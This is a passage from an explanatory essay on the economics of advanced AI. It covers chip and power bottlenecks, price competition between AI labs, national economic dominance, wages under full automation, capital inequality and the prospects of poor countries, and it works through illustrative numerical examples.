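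Some companies avoid paying a supplier's markup by making their own chips. Google already does, and Korinek and Vipra report that Amazon and Microsoft were working on theirs. Korinek and Vipra also note that prices for customers can fall when one company both makes chips and develops AI, because only one company adds a markup. But that company could deny chips to its rivals.

### Licences, data, power and land

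If permits are the bottleneck, permit holders collect the gain. Suppose a city's licensed clinics can offer 1,000 appointments a day. Each costs $80 to provide and sells for $100. AI then cuts the cost to $20. If the city issues no new licences and appointments remain scarce, the price stays at $100 and the clinics' profit per appointment rises from $20 to $80. If new clinics can open freely, competition pushes the price towards $20 and patients get most of the benefit.

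Private data can be similarly valuable. A general AI model may need a manufacturer's records of its machines, defects and deliveries to run the factory well, and no AI laboratory can collect them elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra expect such records to be a valuable source of training data in many industries. A firm that owns them can bargain for a lower price on AI or sell access to the records, unless AI becomes good enough to manage without them.

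A shortage of electricity would take income away from people who don't use AI. If a chip earns $2 an hour and uses 10 cents' worth of power, its owner could pay ten times as much for power and still have half the revenue left for other costs. Few households or steelworks could pay that much. Power plant owners would gain until new plants opened, and other customers would pay more or use less.

Land is a less likely source of large fortunes in the near term, because natural resources earn only a small share of income today. The price of a median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, where solar panels and robot factories could be built. Trammell expects natural resources' share of income to approach 100 percent only once panels and factories have filled the world.

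Most homeowners would not gain much even then. A house gets most of its value from the building itself or from being near other people, and neither helps produce chips or robots.

### Tasks that people keep

Jones uses radiologists and Uber drivers to show why partial automation can help workers while full automation hurts them. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them now than there were then, and their pay is higher. By contrast, a self-driving car replaces everything an Uber driver is paid to do.

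Suppose a radiologist handles 20 cases a day at $40 each, and AI takes over three-quarters of the work on every case. The radiologist can now handle 80 a day. If hospitals order four times as many scans at $15 each, the radiologist's daily earnings rise from $800 to $1,200. But if they order no more scans than before, only a quarter of radiologists are needed. Radiologists' gain therefore depends on demand for scans as well as on which tasks AI leaves to them.

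If such tasks remain throughout the economy, labour's share of income could rise. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) reproduces a thought experiment in which capital's share falls to zero. This could happen if people and machines always complement each other, so that an enormous stock of machines earns almost nothing, or if machines replace people perfectly but become so abundant that, as with air, nobody pays for them.

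Marginal Revolution presents this as a reductio, not a prediction. Complementarity is plausible, and the weak-link models rely on it. Free machines are much less plausible, because building a robot takes energy and other machines' time. Once a robot's expected earnings fell below the cost of building it, owners would stop building them.

### When competition passes the gains to users

In what economists call Bertrand competition, two firms sell the same product and either could serve the whole market, so each undercuts the other until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. Korinek and Vipra thought the market for AI models was close to this in November 2024. Users preferred the top model's answer to the fourth-ranked model's only 58 percent of the time. Sixteen laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead a year earlier, and Meta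 was giving its models away.

A price war also requires spare capacity. Suppose two laboratories can each serve 40 customers, and 100 want the service. Both laboratories are full, so neither gains by undercutting the other, and the price rises until only 80 customers still want to buy. A chip shortage can therefore end a price war between laboratories, but any laboratory that has not already secured its supply of chips will lose the extra income to chip owners.

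If one model is better, its owner can charge for the difference. Suppose the best model saves a customer $100 an hour, the runner-up saves $80, and each costs $5 an hour to run. If the runner-up is sold at cost, its customers gain $75. The leader can then charge up to $25 and leave customers just as well off. If a fast takeoff raises the leader's saving to $1,000 while the runner-up doesn't improve, the leader can charge $925 and customers still gain only $75. Customers' gains depend on the second-best model they can buy, so they benefit much more from a takeoff in which several laboratories advance together.

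### How a market could tip towards one laboratory

Price wars can end with one winner, as they did among many internet platforms. Korinek and Vipra see some of the same forces in AI, including high fixed costs, low running costs and customers who rarely switch. The network effect, which makes a service more useful as more people join, is a weaker force because chatbot users get little direct benefit from other people's use.

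Fixed costs limit how many laboratories can survive. Suppose the market yields $40 billion a year before training costs, and a frontier model costs $5 billion to train. The market can then support eight laboratories. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on training compute has roughly tripled each year. If that continues while the market only doubles each year, there is room for three laboratories after two years and one after four.

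Anthropic's revenue rose more than twelvefold in a year, and it trained most of its 2026 models with fairly modest amounts of compute. If other laboratories have had similar results, the market may be able to support more competitors than before.

A fast takeoff could still produce a monopoly. A laboratory with better internal models can build the next ones sooner, which increases its lead if further progress doesn't become too difficult. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leading laboratories to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. They acknowledge that both measures could spread dangerous capabilities.

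### Lasting advantage for a country

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks the same question about countries or blocs. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead in AI reinforces itself and its rival can no longer restore the balance through its own policies.

Even if ideas spread and leads naturally fade, two of them can keep each other alive. Better AI helps the leader to deploy more of it, and wider use generates experience that improves the AI. The lead grows if

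β × ρ > fading rate of the technology lead × fading rate of the deployment lead

β measures how strongly a lead in deployment speeds up technology, and ρ measures how strongly a lead in technology speeds up deployment. If each lead alone would fade by 20 percent a year, the right side is 0.04, and the leads reinforce each other faster than they fade once β and ρ are both above 0.2.

A chip shortage can strengthen the leader as well as slow it down. A richer bloc can buy more hardware, use AI more widely and become richer still. If its income were 100 times its rival's and it invested a tenth of that in hardware, it would spend ten times the rival's entire annual output on hardware each year.

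Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth of them, the follower caught up or was on course to do so. In half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and the leader was on average only 30 percent richer at the end.

How often the simulations ended in a hundredfold gap largely reflects their assumptions. In 96 percent of these cases, a technology lead directly accelerated its own growth, as in an intelligence explosion. But Sytsma drew the strength of this effect from a range in which more than 60 percent of the values were positive. By a rough calculation, nearly 80 percent of the runs with a positive value ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The simulations are therefore better evidence about which mechanisms matter than about how likely lasting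 dominance is.

Sytsma's results also suggest that late action works only against some mechanisms. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restricts the leader's hardware and slows its AI progress, starting when the leader is already five times as rich. A medium-strength version prevented the hundredfold gap in 6 percent of the cases with self-accelerating technology and in 67 percent of the other cases, of which there were only about 80.

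### Wages when computing can replace any worker

Within a country, the gains could go to the owners of compute even if workers never lose their jobs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that enough compute can replicate any human work, including physical work when it controls machines. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth eventually stops, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. Energy production might be bottleneck work and live entertainment supplementary.

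As computing power grows, it eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

output = *p* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replicate everybody's work, and *p* is what one unit of compute can produce. People and chips now add to output separately, so more chips no longer make people more productive.

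A worker earns what it would cost to replicate their work. Suppose replacing a nurse takes 20 chips that could each produce $1.50 an hour elsewhere. The nurse earns $30 an hour, because hiring the nurse frees those chips for other work. A hundred times as many chips would raise output enormously but leave the nurse's pay at $30 an hour. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than the compute cost of replacing them, because firms would otherwise automate their jobs.

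Labour's share of income is at most *H* / (*Q* + *H*), where *H* is human computing capacity and *Q* is machine computing capacity. Restrepo puts the world's machine capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If 8 billion people each count for 10^16, human capacity is 80,000 times machine capacity, and the cap on labour's share is close to 100 percent. If machine capacity quadrupled every year, it would match human capacity in about eight years, and the cap would fall to 50 percent. Using 10^18 for the brain would delay this by about three years.

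Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to. If the rest of the economy valued their work at less than that, the move would raise total output, which can't happen if markets are already efficient. Individual workers could still lose. The argument assumes that the zone needs nothing scarce apart from people. If it needs land, the workers would have to outbid AI companies for it, and total wages could fall, although wages and land income together would not.

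Pay may even keep rising. In the version of Restrepo's model where AI does research, better technology raises the output of both people and chips. If compute grows by 30 percent a year and ideas get harder to find at the economy-wide rate (a β of 3), output grows by 40 percent a year, and his equations imply that wages grow by 10 percent. Workers would become richer much faster than they do today, even though their share of income would still shrink towards zero.

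The type of bottleneck affects how abruptly wages change. Suppose interpreters earn $60 an hour and new software can do their work. If chips are plentiful, and enough to replace one interpreter rent for $12 an hour, pay drops to $12 almost at once. If chips are so scarce that the same number rents for $80, firms keep the interpreters and switch gradually as rents fall. Scarce chips would give workers more time to adjust to a fast capability takeoff.

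### Who owns the capital

If most income goes to capital, inequality depends on who owns it. Trammell and Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when more capital made workers scarcer and raised their wages, but will be right once machines can replace workers.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They think the coefficient for income might reach 0.95 if almost all income came from capital. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Ordinary savers also can't easily buy shares in many of the most valuable AI companies, because those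 companies are private.

Fast growth makes differences in saving matter more. Suppose two families have equal wealth and live on its returns. One reinvests 90 percent of those returns and the other reinvests 50 percent. After 30 years, the family that saves more is 1.8 times as rich as the other if the annual return is 5 percent, and more than 8 times as rich if it is 20 percent.

Trammell and Patel recommend a worldwide progressive tax on capital. A single country would struggle to tax capital this way because investors could put new money elsewhere. If capital earns 5 percent and investors move only their returns, a lower-tax country would have twice as much capital as an initially equal rival after about a decade. At a return of 100 percent, this would take a year. A country could tax land, which can't move, but the tax couldn't raise more than landowners earn.

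The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share could rise a long way without approaching 100 percent. Capital stops accumulating, he argues, once its return no longer covers depreciation and the reward savers require. Fast progress raises the return required because it makes machines obsolete. If a $100,000 robot loses 10 percent of its value a year and savers want 5 percent, it has to earn $15,000 a year, but if better models cut its value by 40 percent a year, it has to earn $45,000. Capital's share might then settle at 60 or 70 percent, and a tax that reduced investment would lower the wages of workers who still needed machines.

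This is a strong argument about the transition, since workers still receive 45 percent of income in 2030 even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. It is less convincing for a fully automated economy, where Binder's growth estimates imply returns high enough to clear the higher hurdle. Albrecht also overstates the effect of perfect substitution when he writes that it makes labour worthless. In Restrepo's model, labour is still worth as much as the compute it saves.

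Inequality could be extreme even if capital's share of income were below 100 percent. If the share were 70 percent, people without capital would split the remaining 30 percent with every other worker. Whether they were poorer than today would depend on how much the economy had grown.

### Countries that own little AI capital

Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones, on average, for about 75 years. Trammell and Patel attribute this to underused labour, which becomes much more productive when a country imports modern equipment and methods. If machines can do the work anywhere, this advantage disappears. A country with a tenth of a rich country's capital per person would continue to have roughly a tenth of the rich country's income per person, even if both grew quickly.

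Low wages could delay job losses in poor countries. Suppose AI can handle an hour of customer calls for $3. It replaces a worker who earns $20 an hour in a rich country but not one who earns $2 in a poor country. Once the cost falls to $1, it replaces both. A chip shortage would lengthen the delay, whereas a fast fall in the cost of computing could remove the jobs before a poor country had built up other industries.

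Natural resources would help some countries. American firms, for example, are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so they can't replace wages for most poor countries. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

Automated factories could also move to poor countries, since they would no longer need skilled local workers. This would raise local output much more than local income. If a foreign company built a factory that produced $1 billion a year and paid $50 million in local taxes and rent, the country's GDP would rise by $1 billion but its residents would receive only $50 million. Countries with equally suitable sites would compete to offer lower taxes.

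Residents could still benefit as users. If laboratories compete, or give models away as Meta did, a clinic without a specialist could get good medical advice for little more than the cost of running the model. That advice would improve people's lives, but it would not give them an income to buy food, medicines or anything else that remained scarce.
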